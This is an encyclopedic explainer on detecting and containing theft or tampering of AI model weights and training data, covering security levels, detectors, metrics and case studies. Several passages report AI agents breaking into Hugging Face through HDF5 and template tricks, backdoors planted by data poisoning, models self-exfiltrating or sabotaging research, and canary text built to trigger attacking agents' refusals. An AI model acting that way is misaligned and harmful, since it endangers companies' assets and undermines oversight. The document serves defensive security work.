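# AI-based detection and containment of breaches of training data and model weights

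## What is protected, from whom, and with which tools

AI-based breach detection uses machine-learning models, including large language models, to identify break-ins to computer systems and help stop them. Companies that train AI models especially need to protect the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the data from which the model learned. Intrusion detection means looking for signs of unauthorised access in telemetry, the records that machines, networks and accounts produce about their own activity. Containment covers the actions that stop a breach from spreading, such as isolating a machine or revoking a password.

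Most of these defences come from ordinary computer security, and an AI company uses much the same ones as a bank. The difference is that an AI company has model weights to steal, which hold most of the value of a very expensive project in one set of files. Many machines have to read those files all day for the product to work.

### The assets and where they sit

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary of later work. It lists five environments in which a company has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and machines on a customer's premises. Each environment may hold its own copy of the weights. In a company with only moderate security, researchers may also have made untracked copies on other servers.

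Intermediate checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that the training software saves automatically at intervals so that a crashed run can resume. They accumulate in the storage attached to the training machines. A late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the finished model and deserves the same protection, but it may have no particular owner.

Training data sits in bulk storage, often rented from a cloud provider, where many people and programs read it. Much of it comes from the public web or from commercial data sellers, so the company never had sole control of it. The data pipeline is the set of systems that collect, process and deliver this data. Its code is stored in shared repositories and on engineers' laptops, alongside the training code.

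Credentials (passwords, keys and the digital tokens programs use to identify themselves) give access to all the other protected assets. They belong in a dedicated key store but sometimes end up in published code. RAND cites a programmer who scanned every package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud.

### What an intruder gains

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND compared reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Nobody monitors what the thief does with the model, the company's restrictions no longer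 apply, and the company cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of know-how. Stolen weights let the thief use one model immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

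That comparison also helps with training data. Keeping the part from the public web secret has little value, since anyone can collect it again. An intruder who *reads* the data store gains private or licensed material and evidence of how the company selects and cleans its data, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the valuable know-how.

Security specialists class altering the data as a breach of integrity, and theft as a breach of confidentiality. Someone who can write to the data store can add examples that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version in which the poisoned model later gathers the company's secrets and sends them outside the company. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets too little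 attention relative to its importance for national security. Tampering and theft also look different in telemetry, because stealing weights or data requires moving large files, while tampering may take only a few small writes.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security staff often describe an attack as a chain of stages, which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin named the "cyber kill chain". It begins when an attacker gains access by exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated, tricking an employee into giving up a password, finding a key in public code, or hiding malicious code in a library that the company's programs load. The breach of LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, started through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

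The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely holds anything worth taking, and the account on it rarely has permission to read weights. The attacker therefore seeks wider privileges, perhaps by exploiting a second flaw or collecting passwords and keys left on the machine. Those privileges give access to other machines, and the attacker moves from one to the next (lateral movement) until reaching one that can read the weights or write to the data store.

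The last stage of a theft is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the system. Attackers often gather and compress the files in one place first, then send them out among the rest of the egress, which is all traffic leaving the network. Tampering takes fewer steps because it ends with a write to storage, and no valuable data has to leave the system.

Each stage of an attack leaves traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar place, a program running with new permissions, a connection between two servers that had never exchanged data, or a long upload at night. Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. Correlation means combining several weak signals into one account of a possible attack. This helps because a defender who notices any stage before the last can still prevent the theft.

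Some attackers skip the early stages of the chain. A malicious employee already has access, and so does an outsider who borrows someone else's. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights, but the way in is the same. In such cases defenders have no break-in to detect and must look for unusual activity from a valid account. The attacker can also be an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. Agents can work through the same stages, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026.

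A customer can get at a model's abilities without breaking into any system. In distillation, the customer sends the model many questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. In model extraction, the customer calculates some of the model's weights from its outputs. RAND lists both as ways to steal a model, and recommends limiting how fast any one customer can query it and blocking suspicious patterns of questions. Tools that look for breaches do not address the problem, because the customer uses a valid account, gains no extra privileges and moves no weight file.

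### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably withstand attackers in the class with the same number, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND was more cautious about SL5, which it described as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

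| Class and level | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | What the level adds in monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | A log of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit; control or regular searches for stray copies of the weights |
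| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Automated anomaly detection; human review of samples; regular checks for compromise and for altered software |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | An alert on any communication outside a small set of understood behaviours; hardware protection for the logs |
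| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nothing new in monitoring; the emphasis moves to isolating the weights |

SL3 is the most relevant level for AI-based detection because it is the first at which RAND asks for automated anomaly detection. RAND's examples of anomalies include jumps in traffic volume, unusually long connections, a sudden rise in the number of connections, and large amounts of model output that no human could read. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 overall. If so, they should already be running such detectors, but this is one writer's estimate and not an audit.

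RAND based the levels on judgement, informed by the literature and interviews with about thirty specialists, rather than on measured detection rates. It offered them as a way to calibrate, not as a standard to comply with. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed a good deal on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

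The scheme was a starting point and deliberately covered only the theft of weights, not the secrecy or poisoning of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended it, keeping the attacker classes unchanged and adding a second set of levels for know-how. They list 44 ways to steal know-how, compared with RAND's 38 for weights. Some of the 44, such as a conversation at a conference, leave no telemetry, which limits what any detector can do to protect know-how.

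*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements, with the aim that companies could meet them by 2028 or 2029. The first draft, dated March 2026, adds research software and the inputs and outputs of models to the list of assets, and it covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It puts weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection, and it sets a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth that is meant to hold even if all other protections fail. It also requires companies to screen all outside data for planted attacks before use, though according to the draft even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft treats AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a form of insider threat, but leaves specific countermeasures for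 later versions.

Another follow-up, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is a practical guide to the risks for developers and policy staff. Nevo's follow-up, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the top security level.

### The tools

A signature rule describes a known sign of attack and raises an alert whenever that sign appears. An alert is a detector's report that one or more events may be an attack. The sign might be the digital fingerprint of a known piece of malware, or a sequence of commands that a particular criminal group uses. A good rule produces few false alarms, and an analyst can see at once why it raised an alert. However, a rule can only detect kinds of attack that someone has already seen and described. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the company's own copying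 software may not match any rule.

An anomaly detector models normal activity and scores how far new activity departs from it. In the simplest mathematical form, it uses past telemetry to estimate the probability *p(x)* of an event with features *x* (which account, which machine, what hour, how many bytes), computes a score such as −log *p(x)*, and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Rarer events get higher scores. For example, if an engineer's account normally reads two gigabytes a day from the store that holds the weights, and one day reads 400, the detector can flag the event without a rule that mentions that engineer or that amount.

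Anomaly detection will also flag an engineer who has just been assigned to a new project, because researchers do unusual things for good reasons. An attacker who copies slowly enough to resemble an ordinary user can stay under the threshold. Companies therefore tend to run signature rules and anomaly detectors together. RAND's SL4 makes anomaly detection stricter by defining normal use very narrowly. Staff investigate any communication that fits no understood use, then either add it to the permitted set or treat it as a breach. This is workable for a few tightly controlled connections to the weights, but RAND doubts that it would be for a whole company.

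Both kinds of detector produce alerts. Human analysts have traditionally triaged these, deciding which are real and how urgent each one is. A language model can do part of this work by reading the alert together with the surrounding records and proposing a verdict with reasons. An investigating agent also searches the logs itself, follows a suspicious account from machine to machine, and assembles a timeline for an analyst to check.

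Automated response is software that contains a suspected breach without waiting for a person, by revoking a credential, cutting a machine off from the network, or blocking an outgoing connection. It acts faster than a person could, but a false alert can lead it to disrupt the company's own work. Isolating the wrong machine, for example, can halt a training run that occupies thousands of processors.

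### How to measure them

Three of the standard measures concern accuracy, and an invented example is enough to define them. Over one month, a company records 10,000 sessions in which an account accesses the weight store. Ten belong to attackers and 9,990 are harmless. The detector raises an alert on eight of the attackers' sessions and 100 of the harmless ones.

- The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
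- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert: 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

The second and third figures describe the same detector and are easy to confuse. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, about thirteen in every fourteen alerts would be false, because attacks are so rare among the sessions.

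The other two measures are time to detect, which runs from the start of a breach to its discovery, and time to contain, which runs from discovery until the breach is stopped. Suppose an intruder first logs in at 9:00. A detector raises an alert at 10:00, but the alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens it at 15:00 and recognises an attack. By 16:30 the company has revoked the stolen credentials and isolated the machines. Time to detect is six hours, not one, because an alert counts as a discovery only once someone has judged it. Time to contain is an hour and a half. Language-model triage can shorten the five hours in the queue, and automated response can shorten the ninety minutes after it. Copying out a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours, so in this example an intruder who started at 10:00 would have finished before the analyst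 opened the alert.

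## Deciding what to record and where to place sensors

A detector can only score activity that a sensor has recorded. In the weight store example, the company could count the attackers' sessions because the store logged every access. Many systems around an AI model keep no such log by default, or keep one without the details an investigator needs. Recording everything would take too much storage and staff time, so a company has to choose what to record.

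Deciding what to record and where to place sensors is harder in AI infrastructure than in an ordinary office network. Legitimate transfers are so large that a stolen copy of the weights can go unnoticed among them. Some machines open files from unknown sources all day. Researchers and programs often share a credential, so the account name in a log doesn't identify who or what used it. Research environments also tend to have fewer sensors than customer-facing systems, partly because researchers constantly install new software and monitoring tools can slow or break their experiments.

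### Data-processing workers

A data-processing worker is a program that converts raw files, such as a dataset uploaded by a stranger, into a form that training software can read. It normally repeats the same steps of fetching a file, parsing it and writing the result. It rarely needs to open a command shell, download a program or search for passwords, so those actions are good signals of a breach.

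The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began on such a worker. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, matched public accounts of the attack to detection rules. The attacking agents abused the worker's file loader in two ways. First, they used a malicious dataset in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets in which a file can declare that part of its contents is stored elsewhere on the disk. The dataset pointed the loader at the worker's own files, and the loader returned the worker's source code and secrets. Second, they wrote code into a template and used Jinja2, a tool that fills in text templates, to run it.

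Elastic recommends listing every program that parses untrusted datasets or model files, then watching which other programs each one starts. A queue runner that suddenly launches a shell or a download tool deserves urgent attention. This monitoring would probably have missed the HDF5 trick, however, because the loader read the files itself without starting another program. Catching that step requires a sensor that records file reads as well as program launches.

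An intruder who finds credentials on a worker will try them elsewhere, which leaves traces in other logs. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, can keep an audit log of requests to its control interface. Elastic's list of suspicious requests includes reading many stored secrets in quick succession, checking the current account's permissions, issuing a new access token for a service, and creating a container with control over the underlying machine. In Amazon's cloud, a program can also look up which account it is using. A worker seldom needs to do this, but someone who has just found a key often does. Elastic suggests an alert the first time an account makes that request, or when the request comes from an unfamiliar network. Administrators' scripts and deployment tools make many of the same requests, so interpreting these alerts requires a record of who normally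 makes them.

Code that an attacker runs inside a worker acts under the worker's own account, so the log records odd behavior by a legitimate service rather than an unfamiliar login. Elastic therefore prefers rules about outcomes, such as a program reading credentials or contacting an unusual destination, to rules that exempt everything an approved tool does. A worker's first connection to any new destination is a better signal than a match on a list of known malicious addresses, because the Hugging Face intruders sent instructions and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself.

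Elastic has a product to sell, and it tested its alert-correlation tool on a replay built from mock data. Its list is a sensible guide to what to record but does not measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

### Training clusters, weight storage and model registries

A training cluster produces three useful kinds of record. The scheduler, which assigns work to machines, logs who submitted each job and where it ran. The storage system logs reads and writes, and the network logs connections that leave the cluster. In normal operation, internal traffic is very heavy, training jobs save checkpoints at regular intervals, and few connections go outside the cluster.

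Data volume is a poor signal of theft at the weight store. Suppose a model has one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, so a full copy takes two terabytes. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour writes 48 terabytes a day, and each server that loads the finished model reads two terabytes whenever it restarts. Copying the model once involves the same amount of reading as one restart, so a volume threshold low enough to detect the theft would also trigger an alert at every restart.

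The storage log is more useful when compared with the scheduler's log. If a machine reads the weights, the scheduler should have given it a job that needs them. A read with no matching job is suspicious whatever its size. The comparison works only if both logs use the same names for machines and accounts and their clocks are synchronized. Shared credentials make it much less effective. If forty researchers use one account, one of them will nearly always have a job that appears to justify the read.

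A model registry is a catalogue of a company's models that lists each version, where its files are and who approved it. Useful signals include a download by an account that has never used that model, and a change to the list of people who may use it. The registry can also hold a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Recomputing the hash reveals tampering, even if only a few bytes changed. The hash also changes when a team legitimately saves the model in a more compact number format, which causes a false alarm. The hash cannot reveal a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned training data, because the company would compute the original hash after training, when the backdoor was already there.

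The registry's log does not cover automatic checkpoints or researchers' stray copies, so the company has to search for those separately. Normal activity is hardest to define in research environments, where a researcher may load an old checkpoint at midnight, dump its internal values to disk and never do it again. A company can reduce the problem by making the weights available only through one service that logs every request. The alternative is to put sensors on every machine that might hold a copy. Measuring outbound traffic at the network's edge gives some protection to copies the company has lost track of.

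### Inference servers

An inference server runs a finished model to answer users' requests. It typically reads the weights once, at startup, and keeps them in memory, so another full read while it is running is unusual. The server sends out fairly small amounts of text. A useful log records the API key used for each request, the address the request came from, the model that answered, and the amount of text sent in each direction.

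Logs often omit the text sent to and from a model. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run sexual chat services on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models. The security firm Permiso investigated several victims and found that none had turned on full logging. The default logs left out users' prompts and the models' answers, so the victims could not see what the intruders were doing with the models. Permiso then turned on full logging in its own account and deliberately published one of the account's keys. Someone picked up the key within minutes, and Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests over two days.

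Full logs contain customers' private text and are themselves worth stealing. Counting tokens, the units of text that a model processes, is cheaper and less intrusive. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* summarises joint advice from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend sending token counts to the system that collects a company's security logs, and note that an unusual spike may indicate exfiltration. A spike may also come from an attacker trying to exhaust the company's quota or run up its bill, or presumably from legitimate growth in use, such as after a product launch. The guidance mainly concerns cost and continuity of service, with breach detection as a secondary use of the same records.

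A sensor's alerts need to reach the people responsible for acting on them, as an incident at xAI shows. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee's public code contained a key to at least 60 private or specially trained models. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed secrets, sent an automated alert only to the employee on March 2, 2025. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The code disappeared from public view within hours.

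The key was also tied to that employee's account, so if a stranger had used it, xAI's log would have shown the requests coming from that account. Only details such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual choice of models could have distinguished the stranger from the employee.

### Staff accounts and the case of Linwei Ding

For staff accounts, companies usually record the time and network address of each login, the device, the second authentication factor, and transfers of files to outside services. Normal activity is one person working from one place on a known laptop. These records are good for detecting a stolen password but much less useful for catching an employee who is allowed to read the material and decides to take it.

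The best-documented case of insider theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He took designs for the computers that train and run models, not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the files covered two versions of Google's own AI chip, the systems it built from graphics processors, and the software that assigns work across its data centres. His job gave him permission to see this kind of confidential material.

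Google had plenty of sensors. The indictment describes a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, including uploads to file-sharing services. Google also kept badge scans, login addresses and two-factor records in one database, which automated tools and analysts checked regularly. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system would raise an alert.

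Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's source files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF, and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. The indictment does not explain exactly why this worked. A likely reason is that the new PDFs no longer had the originals' names, labels or fingerprints, which a data-loss tool might look for. The amount of data was also tiny compared with a set of model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that he took more than two thousand pages.

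The uploads ran from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a different personal account, and this time Google detected the upload. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the files because he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his two Chinese companies. He resigned on December 26.

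Information from outside Google's logs led the company to the earlier theft. On December 29, The Wire China reports, Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as the head of a start-up. According to the indictment, Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Investigators also checked camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China. Comparing badge scans with logins would not necessarily catch this, because it works only if there is also a login from the second location.

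By the measure defined earlier, the time to detect was 587 days, or about nineteen months. Records of the uploads existed throughout, but apparently nobody recognised them as evidence of theft. One practical lesson is to search a person's full history after any confirmed violation, not only the transfer that raised the alert. Another is to keep logs long enough for that search. If Google had deleted its records after twelve months, those covering the first seven months of uploads would have been gone by December 29, including the period when, according to the indictment, the scheduling software was stolen.

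The number of files Ding allegedly took rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in a later one, which the US Department of Justice announced in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the conviction on August 20. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he dismissed all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison.

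Both sides have appealed in the case of former Google engineer Ding. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies, including Ding's start-up and the programme that funded it.

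### Outside contractors and suppliers

Contractors who log in to the company's own systems leave the same records as staff. Their normal activity should be easier to define, since a contractor usually needs only the files for one task. But the company may not know who is using an account, because several people at the contracting firm may share it and the company has no badge scans or managed laptops to compare with the logins.

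AI companies send data to suppliers that label it, store it or run models on it, and the companies' own sensors don't cover those suppliers' networks. A contract can require a supplier to keep logs and report breaches, but the company still depends on the supplier to notice a breach. A canary is one of the few sensors that a company can place inside a supplier's system without access to its logs.

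### Canaries

A canary is a planted file, credential or address that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use raises an alert. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to model files. It relies on a weakness in Pickle, a common way of saving objects in the programming language Python. Loading a Pickle file can run code hidden inside it, which normally makes such files dangerous to open. NVIDIA uses the same weakness for defence, in four steps:

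1. A security engineer asks a canary service for a unique internet hostname and notes where the canary will go.
2. A script takes a real model file and adds a few lines of code that look up that hostname. The model still works as before.
3. The engineer gives the altered file a tempting name and puts it in private storage where authorised users have no reason to look.
4. When an intruder downloads the file and loads it, the hidden code looks up the hostname. The canary service receives the lookup and alerts the company.

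The hostname is unique, so the alert also identifies which storage location the intruder reached. The design detects nothing between the third and fourth steps, because copying the file does not run the code. A thief who loads the model offline never triggers the lookup, and one who loads it at home triggers it only after the copy has left. An alert on any read of the decoy would come sooner. Safetensors, which NVIDIA recommends as a more secure format for model files, is meant to hold no executable code, so a company that follows that advice needs the read alert anyway.

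In 2026, the security firm Dragos used canaries on a much larger scale to find out what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that a team under Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November. The prompts contained unique web links and working but worthless credentials. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider, so any later use of the secret identified the request that had leaked. He also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to use of the secrets.

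The team found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. Intruders took about 200 keys to Amazon's cloud, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. UA.News adds that a provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model processed them. Moore inferred that the thieves were copying data where requests entered the provider's system, which a customer could hardly have learned from its own logs.

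OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model providers, removed three of them and adopted the canary method for its own checks. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three companies published disclosures. According to ENTER.CO's account of them, an AI coding agent at Together AI had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server. Novita had misconfigured its routing and sent some requests to another company.

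Novita's explanation shows how a canary alert can mislead. A planted secret that turns up in the wrong place proves that data travelled there, but the cause may be a configuration error or a broken privacy promise instead of a break-in. An account login with a planted key is much harder to explain innocently than a visit to a planted link, which an automated scanner might follow without anyone reading the prompt.

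Even so, canaries raise far fewer false alarms than anomaly detectors. In the earlier example, most of the detector's alerts were false because it checked thousands of harmless sessions, whereas harmless sessions should almost never touch a canary. NVIDIA expects few false positives from a well-placed canary, and any that occur will probably come from backup software, file indexers or a curious employee.

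Canaries do worse on coverage. Suppose a company hides ten canaries among 1,000 credentials. An intruder who tries 100 credentials at random has a 90% chance of missing any particular canary and about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of missing all ten, so the company catches this intruder about 65% of the time. If the intruder tries only five credentials, the chance of catching them drops to about 5%. Canaries are good at catching attackers who search widely, but they would have done little against Ding, who copied material he was authorised to use and had no need to explore.

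AI agents may be especially prone to searching widely. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, gave agents built on five leading models an imitation corporate cloud account with ten possible routes of attack. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the canary raised an alert in every case. Tracebit also put text inside the canary to trigger the attacking model's safety refusals. Agents completed at least one route in 91% of runs without a canary and 15% of runs with one. The vendor ran this experiment itself, in a mock account, and did not test models stripped of their safety training. A patient human who suspects a decoy might also do better than these agents.

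A company can sensibly use both methods. Canaries are cheap and work well in places where no ordinary user should go and in suppliers' systems that the company cannot monitor directly. Anomaly detectors are needed where thieves would open the same files as legitimate users.

| Asset | Signal to record | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Data-processing worker | It starts a shell, reads its own secrets or contacts a new destination | A new type of dataset that needs a new conversion tool |
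| Cluster control system | An account lists secrets, requests tokens or creates a privileged container | Deployment software or an administrator's script |
| Training cluster | A machine reads a checkpoint without a matching job | An engineer copying files by hand to repair a crashed run |
| Weight store and model registry | A new account reads a whole model, or a file no longer matches its hash | A new team member, or a model saved again in a smaller format |
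| Inference server | It reads the weights again while running, or a key's token use jumps | A software update or a product launch |
| Staff account | Files go to a personal account, or a badge and a login appear in different places | An employee saving personal documents, or using a connection that hides their location |
| Contractor's account | It opens files outside its assigned task or logs in from an unfamiliar device | A new assignment, or a replacement laptop |
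| Data held by a supplier | Someone uses a credential or link planted in the data | The supplier's link scanner, or a routing mistake |
| Decoy model file | Any account reads or loads it | Backup software or a file indexer |

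## Building and testing an anomaly detector

Building an anomaly detector from logs takes five steps: choosing features, learning what normal activity looks like, scoring new activity, setting a threshold, and retraining as normal activity changes. Researchers put most of their effort into the learning step, but in daily use the threshold matters at least as much because it determines how many false alerts staff have to read.

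### From telemetry to features

A detector works on numbers, so engineers convert each record into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. For the weight store, one row might cover one account for one hour and hold the bytes it read, the files it opened, the network destinations it contacted and the jobs the scheduler had given it. Byte counts run from zero into the trillions and would otherwise outweigh the other features, so engineers usually take logarithms and rescale every feature to a similar range. Program names and file paths are text, which engineers commonly convert with word2vec, a small neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts.

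The features limit what any model can detect. Without the number of jobs, for example, weight theft would look the same as a server restart.

Some features make a detector look better than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested several detectors on recorded network traffic and removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps before training. A model trained on those fields can score well by memorising which machine the attacker used or when the attack happened, which won't help it detect the next attack.

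### Three kinds of detector

An isolation forest works because unusual records are easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm takes a random sample of rows, then picks a random feature and a random cut-off between that feature's smallest and largest values. It splits the rows into two groups at the cut-off, and keeps splitting each group in the same way until every row stands alone or the process reaches a depth limit. An account that read 400 gigabytes when all the others read less than five will probably stand alone after two or three splits, whereas an ordinary account may need ten.

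The algorithm repeats this with a hundred or more random samples and computes the score

*s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)*

where *h(x)* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate row *x*, and *c* is the average for a typical row in a sample of that size. For samples of 256 rows, *c* is about 10.2. A row that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only three scores about 0.82. The method is fast and needs no examples of attacks. However, each cut looks at a single feature, so the forest is weaker at finding odd combinations of ordinary values.

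An autoencoder is better suited to odd combinations. It is a neural network that squeezes each row into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original row from them. Zaro's version reduced 82 features to 64 numbers, then to 16, and expanded them again, and it trained only on harmless traffic. Sixteen numbers cannot hold 82 unrelated values, so the network has to learn how the features usually vary together. The score is the reconstruction error,

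*s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²*

which is the sum of the squared differences between the row *x* and the rebuilt row *x̂*.

The network can give a high score to an unusual combination of values even when neither value is unusual alone. Suppose that, after rescaling, an account's hourly reads from the weight store and its hourly number of jobs are normally equal, and the network compresses both into one number. It rebuilds a busy but normal hour, (3, 3), exactly, so the error is 0. It rebuilds an hour of heavy reading with no jobs, (3, 0), as (1.5, 1.5), so the error is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

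Both methods treat each row separately and lose the links between events, which a provenance graph keeps. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and each edge is an operation such as reading, writing or executing. If a data-processing worker opens a dataset, starts a shell and contacts a new address, the graph joins those events into one path.

*PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) divides the construction of a graph detector into seven stages. Software parses the raw records into a graph, removes redundant edges, and turns names and paths into numbers. It cuts the graph into pieces that fit in memory, each covering 15 minutes by default, and trains a model on harmless activity. It then scores new activity against a threshold. An optional last stage ranks the results for analysts.

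Orthrus and Velox, two detectors from overlapping research groups, both train a model to predict the operation on an edge from the two nodes it connects. Each edge gets the −log *p* score described earlier, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the operation that took place. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.98 to a conversion program reading a dataset file and 0.005 to the program executing it, a read scores 0.02 and an execution scores 5.3. Each process's score is the highest score among its edges.

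The two detectors differ in how much context they use. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes Velox as a small neural network that uses only the text at each end of an edge: file paths, command lines and network addresses. Orthrus also uses each node's recent activity and its neighbours, which it processes with a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the edges. After flagging suspicious nodes, Orthrus traces their connections to reconstruct the attack's path.

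### Setting the threshold

A company sets the threshold on validation data, which are harmless records that it kept out of training. It can choose the false-positive rate directly. For example, Zaro put each threshold at the 99th percentile of the validation scores, so about 1% of similar harmless traffic would raise an alert.

Many graph detectors instead use the highest score in the validation data as the alert threshold. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that this makes the false-positive rate depend on the amount of validation data. If new harmless events come from the same distribution as the *N* validation events, each has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them. For ten million new events, the company should expect about ten false alerts if it used a million validation events, and about a thousand if it used 10,000. When Moon and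 colleagues discarded part of one trained detector's validation data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the test data stayed the same.

### The base-rate problem

Attacks are so rare that even a low false-positive rate can bury them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for intrusion detection. The base rate, *b*, is the share of events that are malicious. Let *D* be the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* events, *bN* are malicious and raise *DbN* true alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless and raise *F*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

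*P = Db / (Db + F(1 − b))*

Suppose a company records ten million events a day, of which ten are malicious, so *b* is one in a million. If its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises an average of 9.9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day. Its precision is about 0.1%, so an analyst would open around a thousand false alerts for each real one.

A better detection rate hardly helps. Raising *D* to 100% adds a tenth of an alert a day. To find the false-positive rate that makes half of all alerts real, set *P* to 1/2. The two terms in the denominator must then be equal, so

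*F = Db / (1 − b) ≈ 0.00000099*

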